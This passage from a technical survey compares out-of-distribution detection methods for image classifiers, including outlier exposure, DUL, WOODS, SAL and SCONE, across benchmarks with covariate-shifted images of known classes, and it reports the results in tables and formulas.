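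A small shift in the logits can also reverse a gap of 0.18. If a new camera raises the wrong logit by 0.5 relative to the right one, a classifier with a gap of 3 still predicts the right class, but one with a gap of 0.18 does not. Training ends long before a network reaches the ideal prediction, and logit errors of this size are normal.

A known class under new conditions can easily end up in this part of the table. Images that look like ImageNet's truck photographs are rare or absent in CIFAR-10, but there are thousands of them among the outliers. If the ID data contains nothing like a given image, the ideal prediction is exactly uniform and the top class is arbitrary. The detector will probably also flag the image, because its MSP is close to the minimum.

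The outlier weight λ and the density ratio $r$ enter the formula only as a product. Lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the ideal gap at $r$ = 100 from 0.18 to 0.69, so a smaller weight should do less damage, but Li and colleagues tested only λ = 0.5. Tuning λ on ordinary validation images won't show whether a smaller weight does less damage, because most of them have a small $r$ and keep a wide gap at any reasonable weight.

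### Full-spectrum tests

Ordinary training doesn't avoid the problem of shifted known classes either. Full-spectrum detection tests for this problem by counting covariate-shifted images of known classes as ID, so a detector must accept them and flag only new classes. Zhang and colleagues built such a test for ImageNet-1K from three other sets. ImageNet-C contains images with 15 kinds of artificial damage at five strengths, and they drew 10,000 of these at random. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected by a similar procedure to the originals.

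The near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10 points, and far-OOD results followed a similar pattern. The table gives three scores for a ResNet-50 with ordinary cross-entropy training (AUROC, %):

| Score | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 | 60.79 | 85.23 | 72.32 |
| GradNorm | 72.96 | 62.70 | 90.25 | 83.49 |
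| SHE | 73.78 | 61.21 | 90.92 | 83.04 |

GradNorm uses the size of the gradients that an input produces, and SHE compares an input's features with those of the training images in each class. MOS had the smallest near-OOD drop, from 72.85% to 66.17%. It is a training method that first sorts images into broad groups of classes and then classifies them within a group.

None of the detectors in this ImageNet-1K test used outlier training, because OpenOOD supplies no training outliers at that scale, so OE did not cause the drops. The results show that a detector can confuse new conditions with new classes even without outlier training. They don't show whether OE makes the confusion worse.

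AUROC also doesn't separate needless alarms from useful ones here. The classifier's accuracy was 76.18% on the standard test images and 54.35% once the shifted images were added, so it mislabels nearly half of the images that count as ID. Flagging one of these mislabelled images lowers a detector's AUROC, even though the flag would have prevented an error.

### New classes from the same source: ImageNet-OOD

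A change of style can also make a detector look better than it is. A detector that reacts only to style will score well if the new classes in a test come from a different collection than the known ones. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) removed most of this advantage by using 31,807 images from 637 classes of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-1K comes.

They did more to clean the set than compare class names. They excluded every broader or narrower category of a known class, so "frozen dessert" was removed because ImageNet-1K contains ice cream. They dropped all living things, whose categories overlap in ways that WordNet doesn't record. They also spent 20 hours choosing classes by eye, to avoid pairs such as violin and viola that people can hardly tell apart in photographs.

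They then tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. The table shows average AUROCs for five of the scores (%), with the set that counts as ID named first:

| Score | ImageNet-1K and OpenImage-O | ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 |
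| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 |

The newer scores beat MSP by 3 to 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, whose photographs come from a different collection, but by less than one point or not at all on ImageNet-OOD. Every figure in the last column is below 50%, so the detectors usually rate a painting or cartoon of a known class as more unfamiliar than a photograph of a new class, though MSP makes this mistake least often.

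OOD scores can respond to blur and noise even when a network has learned no classes. Yang and colleagues computed the usual scores for five ResNet-50s with random weights. These networks have no training distribution, so AUROC should be 50% on any test set. It was about 50% for ImageNet-OOD, but the scores still flagged blurred images as OOD and accepted noisy ones as ID.

Trained networks can be sensitive to small changes too. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. The network still gave the right answer with 98% confidence, and by MSP the image still ranked as more familiar than 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD images. By ViM, it ranked above more than 99% of them before the zoom but only 61.6% afterwards.

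Their experiments did not include outlier training. The closest test that did was by Wang, Vaze and Han, who also took the new classes for their ImageNet-1K models from ImageNet-21K. OE barely helped with one outlier collection and made results worse with the other. These findings and the poor results on unknown types of scene suggest that much of OE's gain on other test sets depends on a visible difference between collections.

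### Real cameras: ImageNet-ES

Most tests of covariate shift use edited copies of existing images. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) varied the lighting and camera settings instead. They displayed 2,000 Tiny ImageNet photographs on a screen in a dark room and rephotographed them with the lamps on or off, at different sensor sensitivities, shutter speeds and apertures. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 images.

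A ResNet-50 classified 86.3% of the original photographs correctly. On the new ones, its accuracy averaged 50.2% across the manual settings and was 32.2% with the camera's automatic exposure. At the best manual settings, it reached 80.1%.

Baek and colleagues computed OOD scores for these images with EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network. The scores spread over the whole range between those of the familiar photographs and those of the new classes. Any threshold would therefore accept some of the shifted images and reject others, whether the aim was to accept them all or reject them all.

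The study also tested whether a detector accepts the images that the classifier gets right and rejects those it gets wrong. MSP and ODIN, two of the older scores, tracked accuracy fairly well across the 54 manual settings in the test set. ViM tracked it poorly and accepted many images at settings where accuracy was close to zero. On five sets of new classes, the order reversed and ViM was the best of the five scores. A practitioner who chose a detector only by its results on new classes would have picked one of the worst for bad lighting.

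Artificial damage was a poor stand-in for these conditions. Training a ResNet-50 with two strong augmentation methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4%, but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. A good result on CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will be accurate on images from a new camera.

Baek and colleagues acknowledge that photographs of a screen don't reproduce how light falls on solid objects. Their detection tests also used only scores from ordinary networks, so they don't measure how an OE model would respond to images from the same cameras.

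### Ink on skin photographs

The case for flagging familiar classes under new conditions is clearest in medical imaging. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to separate malignant from benign skin lesions, using 25,266 photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They tested the classifiers on photographs with ink or colour charts. The correct labels were still "malignant" and "benign", so these were covariate shifts, not new classes.

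Purple ink lowered accuracy by 20 points and black ink by 9. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. Across ink colours, its detection performance correlated only weakly with the loss of accuracy (r = 0.39), so it did not reliably detect the marks that lowered accuracy most.

The study tested 40 detection methods. The 17 that use features from inside the network had an average AUROC 7.1 points lower for artefacts whose colour differed from that of the lesions than for artefacts of similar colour. For the 13 methods that rely mainly on the network's output, the gap was 1.5 points. According to Anthony and colleagues, the gap is larger for the feature-based methods because colour varies a lot within the training images, so it lies along directions of feature space to which many distance scores give little weight.

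OE was one of five methods in the study that change how the classifier trains. All five had an AUROC below 73% on colour charts, whereas the best feature-based method reached 97.0% on charts with lesion-like colours and 95.5% on the rest. However, the outliers for OE were CIFAR-10 images, and a network can tell airplanes and frogs from skin without learning anything about ink. These results are therefore weak evidence of how OE would perform with photographs of marked skin as outliers. On green, purple and black ink, none of the 40 methods exceeded 75%.

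### Should a detector flag a known class under new conditions?

Zhang and colleagues argue that an image from a known class should not be flagged as unfamiliar just because its appearance has changed. A person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call a blurred dog something new, and a system that withholds its answer on every flagged image would discard correct predictions. Li and colleagues agree for many uses, such as classifying images from another hospital, or typed digits after training on handwritten ones, where users want the classifier to cope with the change.

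Li and colleagues also argue that detecting covariate shifts from a classifier's predictions conflicts with making the classifier robust. Convolutional layers and data augmentation exist largely to keep predictions stable when an image changes in ways that don't affect its class. The better they work, the less a covariate shift changes the predictions.

Anthony and colleagues, by contrast, argue that detectors should catch shifts such as purple ink, which the classifier demonstrably handles badly. Hospitals can often recognise a new scanner or site from an image's metadata, but the metadata doesn't record ink marks, so the detector has to find them in the image. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also argues that detectors should catch covariate shifts, because these can make a network's answers unreliable.

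On ImageNet-ES, the ResNet-50 was right about half the time on average over the manual settings. Rejecting every shifted image would therefore discard all those correct answers, while accepting every one would let through about as many wrong ones. Baek and colleagues instead favour a model-specific definition, which Averly and Chao proposed in 2023, under which a detector should accept an image if the classifier labels it correctly and reject it otherwise.

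This definition suits a system meant to avoid wrong answers, but it has drawbacks. The correct decision for an image can change each time the classifier is retrained, and testing the detector requires labelled images from the new conditions. The definition is also wrong for finding new classes to add to the system, because it would flag a mislabelled cartoon dog even though dogs are already a known class. Yang and colleagues note that finding new classes is a separate use of OOD detection.

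The test should therefore depend on what the classifier is for. A medical classifier that refers doubtful cases to a doctor needs to flag a high share of its errors, whatever their cause. A system that collects photographs of unknown species needs full-spectrum detection, so that unusual pictures of known species don't fill its queue. Wang, Vaze and Han propose a single measure, outlier-aware accuracy, to address the tension between coping with covariate shift and detecting it. However, separate figures for accuracy, flagged known-class images and missed new classes are easier to act on.

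### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues claim more broadly that no small repair will turn a classifier into a good OOD detector. They apply their objection to MSP to the network's features as well, because these indicate only whether an input resembles the training data in the ways that distinguish the known classes.

Li and colleagues show that features and uncertainty scores can both fail to reveal unfamiliar inputs. A ResNet-18 that separated airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy gave dogs almost the same features as cats, and the Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%. Familiar inputs can also produce high uncertainty. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a classifier's predictions for them are rightly uncertain. With only such photographs as the ID data, several uncertainty scores had an AUROC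 of only about 60% on ImageNet-OOD.

Choosing better features would help, but the best choice depends on the unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues used both ID and OOD data to select the most useful directions in feature space, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average. But directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and nature photographs. Li and colleagues conclude that OE has the same problem, because features that separate the ID data from one set of outliers often don't separate it from another.

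Whether one of their examples counts as a failure depends on the dispute about covariate shift. BART, a language model trained on MultiNLI, judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the threshold that accepts 95% of MultiNLI texts, MSP failed to flag 95.6% of texts from SNLI, a collection based on image captions. But SNLI has the same three labels, so the model may be able to answer many of its questions. Accepting SNLI texts is a failure only if the detector is supposed to flag a change of style.

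*Position* (2026) endorses the critique and calls for models of the joint distribution of inputs and labels, arguing that predictive uncertainty is not enough. Li and colleagues' own results suggest that this would not be enough either, because models that fitted the ID data better were not always better detectors. Suppose a model learns the frequencies of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds, with dogs and cats equally common overall. A typical dog then gets a likelihood 100 times lower than a typical cat, although both are familiar. Detection requires comparing the ID data with some other distribution, which a model of the ID data alone can't do.

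Uncertainty about the class is still often useful for judging whether a prediction is likely to be wrong, which is a different question from whether the input belongs to a new class. When Yang and colleagues counted misclassified images of known classes as inputs to reject, along with all images of new classes, MSP beat every newer score in all five comparisons. With ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-OOD, its AUROC was 86.9%, against 84.1% for the maximum logit. The maximum logit had looked slightly better at detecting new classes only because it gave higher ranks to misclassified ImageNet photographs.

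The claim about distributions also applies only partly to OE. OE's ideal score reflects the density ratio, so training makes the network compare two distributions. Li and colleagues estimate a limit on feature-based detection by training a linear classifier to separate ID from OOD features. That limit doesn't apply to OE, because they measured it on networks trained without outliers, and outlier training can change the features.

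Outlier exposure (OE) trains a classifier to distinguish two datasets, which can differ in style as well as in their classes. If a CIFAR-10 model is trained with ImageNet outliers, an ImageNet photograph of a truck and one of an unknown animal may both resemble the outliers far more than the in-distribution data. The prediction that minimises the OE loss is then nearly uniform for both, although only the animal belongs to a new class.

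## Training for new classes and shifted conditions together

Outlier exposure (OE) can make a classifier unsure about known classes in new conditions, not only about new classes. Some methods try to prevent this by changing the loss on outliers. Others train on unlabelled inputs from the deployed system, which can contain both new conditions and new classes.

### A theorem about the trade-off

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, prove a lower bound on a classifier's loss on shifted images of known classes:

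$$L_{\text{shift}} \geq C - \sqrt{2}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\left[\sqrt{L_{\text{OE}} - \log K}\right] - 2d$$

Here $L_{\text{shift}}$ is the cross-entropy on the shifted images, and $L_{\text{OE}}$ is OE's uniform cross-entropy on test images of new classes. The distance $d$ between the two kinds of image is how much two networks' predictions differ on shifted images minus how much they differ on new classes, maximised over all pairs of networks of the same design.

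As predictions on new classes become uniform, the middle term goes to zero and the bound rises. For ten cleanly labelled classes, the proof gives $C = 0.8$ if some network of this design can predict a uniform distribution everywhere. With $d = 0$, a network whose predictions on new classes are exactly uniform must therefore have a cross-entropy of at least 0.8 on shifted images.

That is weaker than it sounds, because the theorem limits the loss, not the accuracy. For example, a network that always gives the right class a probability of 0.45 and splits the rest equally among the other classes has a cross-entropy of 0.8 but classifies every input correctly.

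The bound also depends on $d$ being small. Zhang and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that some new classes look very like shifted images of known ones. But suppose a network of this design can be confident on every shifted image and uniform on every new class. Its predictions differ from those of an everywhere-uniform network by 0.9 on shifted images and by 0 on new classes, so $d$ is at least 0.9. The bound is then at most −1, which any network satisfies. The theorem therefore rules out doing both well only if no network of this design could do both anyway.

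The experiments are better evidence of a conflict. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network with OE at several outlier weights and tested its accuracy on images with added Gaussian noise. "Missed" is again the share of OOD images accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID images (%):

| Outlier weight λ | Error on noisy images | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6 | 35.2 |
| 0.0005 | 13.6 | 8.4 |
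| 0.005 | 15.5 | 6.4 |
| 0.05 | 18.0 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 18.5 | 5.6 |

A weight of 0.0005, a thousandth of the usual 0.5, gives almost all of the detection gain with about half of the extra errors. The energy margins of Liu and colleagues showed a similar trade-off, where a weight of 0.001 cut the missed share from 20.6% to 13.5% and raised the error by less than one point. The paper's main results give a much higher error for OE at λ = 0.5 (27.4%), supposedly under the same settings, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures. Still, anyone who already uses OE can easily test a much smaller weight.

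### Decoupled uncertainty learning

A classifier trained with OE can signal that an input is unfamiliar only by flattening its class probabilities. Zhang and colleagues' remedy, decoupled uncertainty learning (DUL), uses a second signal. The network outputs a positive number $\alpha_k$ for each class, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The predicted probability of class $k$ is its mean under this distribution, $\alpha_k / \sum_j \alpha_j$.

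For example, outputs of (90, 5, 5) and (9, 0.5, 0.5) both predict the first class with a probability of 0.9. The second set has a smaller total, so its distribution is more spread out. This spread is the distributional uncertainty, and DUL raises it on outliers while keeping the class prediction where it was:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[-\log p_y\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[\lambda \max(0,\, h_0 + m - h) + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0)\right]$$

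The spread $h$ is the entropy of the Dirichlet distribution, $m$ is a margin, and $h_0$ and $p_0$ are the spread and the prediction before fine-tuning. At test time, the detector uses the spread as its OOD score.

On ImageNet, DUL closely resembles energy training. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha_k = e^{\max(0, z_k)}$ there and measure uncertainty by the sum of the $\alpha_k$. If all the logits are positive, the prediction is the ordinary softmax and the log of the sum is the negative energy. DUL's main addition to energy margins is the KL term.

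The KL term matters because energy training flattens predictions in practice, even though its ideal solution leaves them unchanged. The gradient on each logit is proportional to that class's probability, so training lowers the largest logit fastest. With one outlier collection, energy training raised the average entropy on shifted CIFAR-10 images from 0.11 to 1.05. Adding the KL term to energy training raised accuracy on noisy images from 79.0% to 87.5%, but also raised the missed share from 3.6% to 6.2%. Adding it to OE also restored accuracy but raised the missed share from 6.6% to 29.6%, because the uniform target and the KL term pull the same predictions in opposite directions.

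The main results are below (%). The outliers were TIN-597 for both CIFAR datasets and the other 800 ImageNet classes for ImageNet-200.

| ID data | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy with noise | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary, MSP | 96.11 | 87.35 | 41.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | OE | 95.94 | 80.51 | 11.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | DUL | 96.06 | 87.93 | 6.87 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary, MSP | 80.99 | 55.95 | 74.63 |
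| CIFAR-100 | OE | 80.15 | 46.25 | 26.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | DUL | 80.85 | 56.19 | 23.32 |
| ImageNet-200 | Ordinary, MSP | 85.15 | 74.84 | 58.23 |
| ImageNet-200 | OE | 84.92 | 74.75 | 53.62 |
| ImageNet-200 | DUL | 85.65 | 75.59 | 49.14 |

DUL matched the ordinary network's accuracy on noisy images and detected more outliers than OE in all three cases. OE's accuracy hardly fell on ImageNet-200, where the ID images and the outliers come from the same source. This fits the suspicion that OE lowers accuracy by training the network to recognise an image's source, although the ImageNet-200 test also used a different network and image size.

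OE with TIN-597 raised the CIFAR-10 network's error on JPEG-compressed images from 18.6% to 41.3%. With a different shrunken version of ImageNet, the error was only 21.4%, so the network may have learned to treat compression traces as a sign of TIN-597. With DUL the error was 18.7%.

All of these shifts are artificial. Zhang and colleagues did not test DUL on images from new cameras or other collections, where earlier results for OE were most worrying. They also measured accuracy over all predictions, including those the detector would reject. DUL's average distributional uncertainty rose steadily as they added noise, so a deployed system might withhold many of the correct answers that DUL preserves.

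DUL doesn't need deployment data, but it assumes that the outlier collection contains no examples of known classes. If it contains some, training raises the uncertainty on those classes too. DUL also doesn't remove confident class predictions on outliers, so its class probabilities are unsafe to use without the detector.

### WOODS: learning from unlabelled deployment data

A deployed classifier receives exactly the kinds of input its detector has to handle, but nobody has labelled them as known or new. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, treat them as a mixture in which a share π belongs to new classes and the rest is ordinary ID data. Their method, WOODS, trains the detector to flag as much of the mixture as possible, within two limits:

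- It may flag at most a share α of the labelled ID data.
- The classification loss on the labelled data must stay below a limit τ.

Suppose a tenth of the mixture is new and the detector must accept 95% of ID inputs. Even a perfect detector then accepts 85.5% of the mixture. A detector can get close to that figure only by rejecting the new inputs, so it can learn to find them without labels.

WOODS uses the energy score with a threshold of zero and replaces the counts of flagged inputs with smooth sigmoid functions. Training goes as follows:

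1. Start from the deployed classifier.
2. At each step, draw 128 unlabelled and 128 labelled inputs. Lower the share of unlabelled inputs accepted, plus a penalty for exceeding either limit.
3. After each epoch, adjust the penalties according to how far the network is from each limit.
4. If it still exceeds a limit by more than 0.05, multiply the weight of that penalty by a constant such as 1.5.

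This is a version of the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique for constrained optimisation. Katz-Samuels and colleagues set α to 0.05 and τ to twice the starting classifier's loss.

With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and π = 0.1, WOODS missed 11.5% of OOD images on average, compared with 18.9% for OE trained on the same mixture. In that test, the new images in the mixture came from the same dataset as the OOD test images. Katz-Samuels and colleagues also used 300K Random Images as the new part of the mixture and tested on five other datasets. The average missed shares were then much higher (%):

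| Share of outliers in the mixture | OE | WOODS |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.4 | 59.1 |
| 10% | 73.6 | 54.3 |
| 20% | 64.7 | 50.8 |
| 50% | 53.1 | 47.9 |
| 100% | 45.0 | 46.6 |

WOODS is much better than OE when most of the unlabelled data is familiar, but has no advantage when all of it is new. Shah trained WOODS on a mixture of unlabelled plant photographs and ImageNet-O images, and also names the ratio of familiar to new data as an important factor.

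WOODS therefore works best if future unfamiliar inputs resemble those already in the mixture. Its settings are also harder to choose in practice than in these tests, because the tests used validation data that included images known to be outliers.

The more serious problem is that the mixture model does not account for known classes under new conditions. The first limit protects only inputs that resemble the labelled data. A truck photographed with a new camera is treated like any other unlabelled input, and training pushes the classifier to flag it.

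### SAL: filter first, then train

Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, start from the same mixture but select likely outliers before training on them. The method is called SAL, for "separate and learn":

1. Train a classifier on the labelled data and compute the average gradient of its loss.
2. For each unlabelled input, compute the gradient that would result if the predicted class were correct, and subtract the average.
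3. Find the direction $v$ in which these gradient differences are largest overall. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that contains them.
4. Score each input by the squared length of its gradient difference along $v$. Keep the inputs above a threshold that about 95% of labelled inputs fall below.
5. Train a two-class detector to separate the labelled data from the selected inputs, together with the ordinary classifier.

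A small gradient means the network's prediction already matches the label it is given. For an input with an MSP of 0.999, the gradient on the top logit is −0.001, compared with −0.4 at an MSP of 0.6. The filter therefore finds inputs from new classes when the classifier's confidence is low, but can miss them when it is high.

In a test with Textures as the new images, the filter missed 17% of them for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 30% for a CIFAR-100 classifier. It wrongly selected 1.8% and 3.7% of the ID images, respectively. If a tenth of the mixture is new, about a third of the images selected for CIFAR-100 are ID.

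The second stage seems to handle this. On CIFAR-100, SAL missed an average of 1.9% of OOD inputs across five OOD sets, compared with 7.8% for the better of two WOODS variants. The difference was largest on Places365 scenes, where SAL missed 3.5% and WOODS missed 29.6%. Replacing the filter with GradNorm, a simpler gradient score, raised SAL's average miss rate to 23.8%. SAL's classification accuracy was lower than that of WOODS, at 73.7% compared with 75.2%.

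The mixture again contained images from the same OOD dataset used for testing, so these figures measure how well SAL learns to recognise a kind of unfamiliar input that was already in the mixture.

Du and colleagues also prove bounds on the filter's errors. The guarantee requires unlabelled data that differ enough from the labelled data, a low achievable loss on the labelled data, and a number of labelled inputs that grows in proportion to the number of weights. The experiments used 25,000 labelled images and a network with about two million weights, so the theory explains the idea behind the filter better than the results.

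SAL makes the same assumption as WOODS about known classes. If a new camera makes the classifier unsure about images of trucks, those images will have large gradients, the filter will probably select them, and the detector will learn to reject them.

### SCONE: a margin for shifted inputs

Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, add shifted images of known classes to the mixture explicitly. Their method, SCONE, changes one part of WOODS. Labelled inputs must now have an energy below a negative margin η, and not just below zero:

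$$\min_{\theta, w}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \frac{1}{1 + e^{wE(\tilde{x}_i)}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w(E(x_j) - \eta)}} \leq \alpha, \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_j -\log p_{y_j} \leq \tau$$

The $\tilde{x}_i$ are the unlabelled inputs, the $x_j$ are the labelled ones, θ denotes the network's weights, and the learned number $w$ sets the sigmoid's steepness. Setting η = 0 gives WOODS.

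Without a margin, training moves the boundary as close as possible to the labelled data, and shifted images end up on the wrong side. Pushing the scores of the labelled data well below zero leaves room for images that resemble them.

For two classes, Bai and colleagues prove that this works if every shifted image lies within a distance δ of a labelled image of the same class in feature space, and the logit gap changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If every labelled image is classified correctly and meets the margin, then

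$$\eta < -\log 2 - \frac{L\delta}{2}$$

guarantees that every shifted image gets the right class and passes the detector. For $L\delta = 10$, the margin has to be below −5.7.

The part of the proof showing that the detector accepts a shifted image does not depend on the image's class, so the detector also accepts an image of a new class that lies within δ of a labelled image. SCONE therefore relies on new classes being farther from the labelled data than shifted images are, but near-OOD inputs are often no farther away.

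The effect of the margin shows clearly on CIFAR-10. Half of the mixture consisted of CIFAR-10 images with added noise and a tenth of SVHN house numbers (%):

| Margin η | Accuracy | Accuracy with noise | House numbers missed | Share of mixture flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (WOODS) | 94.9 | 52.8 | 2.1 | 58.5 |
| −2 | 95.0 | 58.5 | 3.2 | 55.5 |
| −10 | 94.7 | 84.7 | 10.9 | 17.3 |
| −20 | 94.8 | 84.6 | 19.0 | 16.2 |

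WOODS flags more than half of the mixture, roughly the noisy images and the house numbers combined. At a margin of −10, the flagged share suddenly falls, and accuracy on noisy images rises by 26 points. Bai and colleagues use that drop to choose the margin without labels. OE does even worse than WOODS on this mixture, with 37.6% accuracy on noisy images, because it pushes every unlabelled image towards a uniform prediction.

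SCONE also beat the ordinary classifier, which got 75.1% of the noisy images right. This gain depends on the mixture containing the right kind of shifted images. Without any, SCONE reached only 76.5%, almost the same as WOODS. As the noisy share rose from 10% to 90%, SCONE's accuracy rose from 78.3% to 86.2%. SCONE used the same margin throughout, so the margin can't be the only reason for this rise. Batch normalisation may have adapted to the noise, but the paper doesn't test this.

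SCONE is more accurate than WOODS on shifted images but worse at detecting new classes. With Places365 as the new images, SCONE missed 37.6%, compared with 30.5% for WOODS and 40.1% for the energy score of an ordinary classifier. With Textures, it missed 37.2%, compared with 15.0% for the Mahalanobis score on an ordinary network. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, SCONE classified 65.3% of noisy images correctly, compared with 44.5% for WOODS, but it missed 27.1% of new images, compared with 10.5% for WOODS.

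The gains were much smaller under a natural change of style. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes. The test measures accuracy on a style for which the classifier had no labelled examples. SCONE averaged 86.4%, against 85.7% for ordinary training. It was six points better on cartoons but almost two points worse on both photographs and sketches.

### Sorting unlabelled images before applying OE

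UDG, from *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), sorts unlabelled images into known and new as training proceeds, so that OE's uniform target applies only to those that seem new. In each epoch, UDG does the following:

1. Compute the features of all labelled and unlabelled images and divide them into clusters.
2. For each cluster, calculate the share that consists of labelled images of one class.
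3. If this share exceeds a threshold, give that label to every unlabelled image in the cluster.
4. Train with cross-entropy on the enlarged labelled set and with the OE loss on the remaining unlabelled images. An extra task, predicting the clusters, helps the network learn from unlabelled images.

This could help with shifted conditions, because a blurred truck that is clustered with labelled trucks becomes a training example of a truck. But early in training the features are poor, so clusters mix known and new classes, and the network then learns from wrong labels. The threshold can also fail when much of the data is unlabelled. A cluster of 50 labelled and 150 unlabelled trucks is pure, but labelled trucks make up only 25% of it. With a threshold of 80%, all 150 unlabelled trucks would stay among the outliers.

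UDG also does badly if the unlabelled collection contains no known classes, as in the OpenOOD tests.

*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* replaces clustering with a simpler rule that can leave doubtful images out:

1. Train for a number of warm-up epochs, then record the energies of all labelled images. Set two thresholds at chosen quantiles of these energies.
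2. In each later epoch, give unlabelled images with very low energy their predicted class as a label. Treat those with high energy as outliers, and ignore the rest.
3. Train with cross-entropy, the OE loss and a contrastive loss. The contrastive loss pulls images of the same class together and treats all the outliers as one more class.
4. Retrain with the final selection, because the early epochs select few known images and the network has too little time to learn from those added later.

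The paper reports clear gains over earlier sorting methods on two benchmarks designed for such mixed collections. Leaving out doubtful images should reduce the number of wrong labels, but it doesn't correct confident mistakes. If the classifier labels a lynx as a cat and gives it a very low energy, the lynx becomes a training example of a cat, which reinforces the mistake.

The opposite error can occur with shifted images of known classes. The thresholds come from labelled images taken under the original conditions, so a truck in fog may have high enough energy to count as an outlier. The method then trains the classifier to give an uncertain prediction for it, as plain OE would. The method therefore suits a collection in which known classes still look much as they did in training.

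### Data augmentation as a rival

Augmentation requires no outliers or deployment data. In OpenOOD's full-spectrum test, AugMix with the SHE score gave the best near-OOD result on ImageNet-1K, with an AUROC of 69.7%, compared with 61.2% for SHE on an ordinary network. Changing only the training images therefore added more than eight points, although the detector is still weak.

This assumes that the artificial changes resemble the real ones. Baek and colleagues found that AugMix and DeepAugment together slightly lowered accuracy on photographs taken with different camera settings. Some augmentations also harm detection. Bai and colleagues tested Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, and found that it raised accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images from 75.1% to 79.2%. But it also raised the share of house-number images that the energy score failed to flag as unfamiliar from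 35.6% to 97.3%.

None of the experiments described here combined AugMix with outlier training. The closest method tested was MixOE, which usually did worse than plain OE. The combination would be easy to test directly by adding AugMix to an existing OE or DUL pipeline and measuring accuracy under a natural shift. The outliers should be augmented as well as the labelled images, because otherwise the network could learn to treat traces of AugMix as a sign that an image is familiar.
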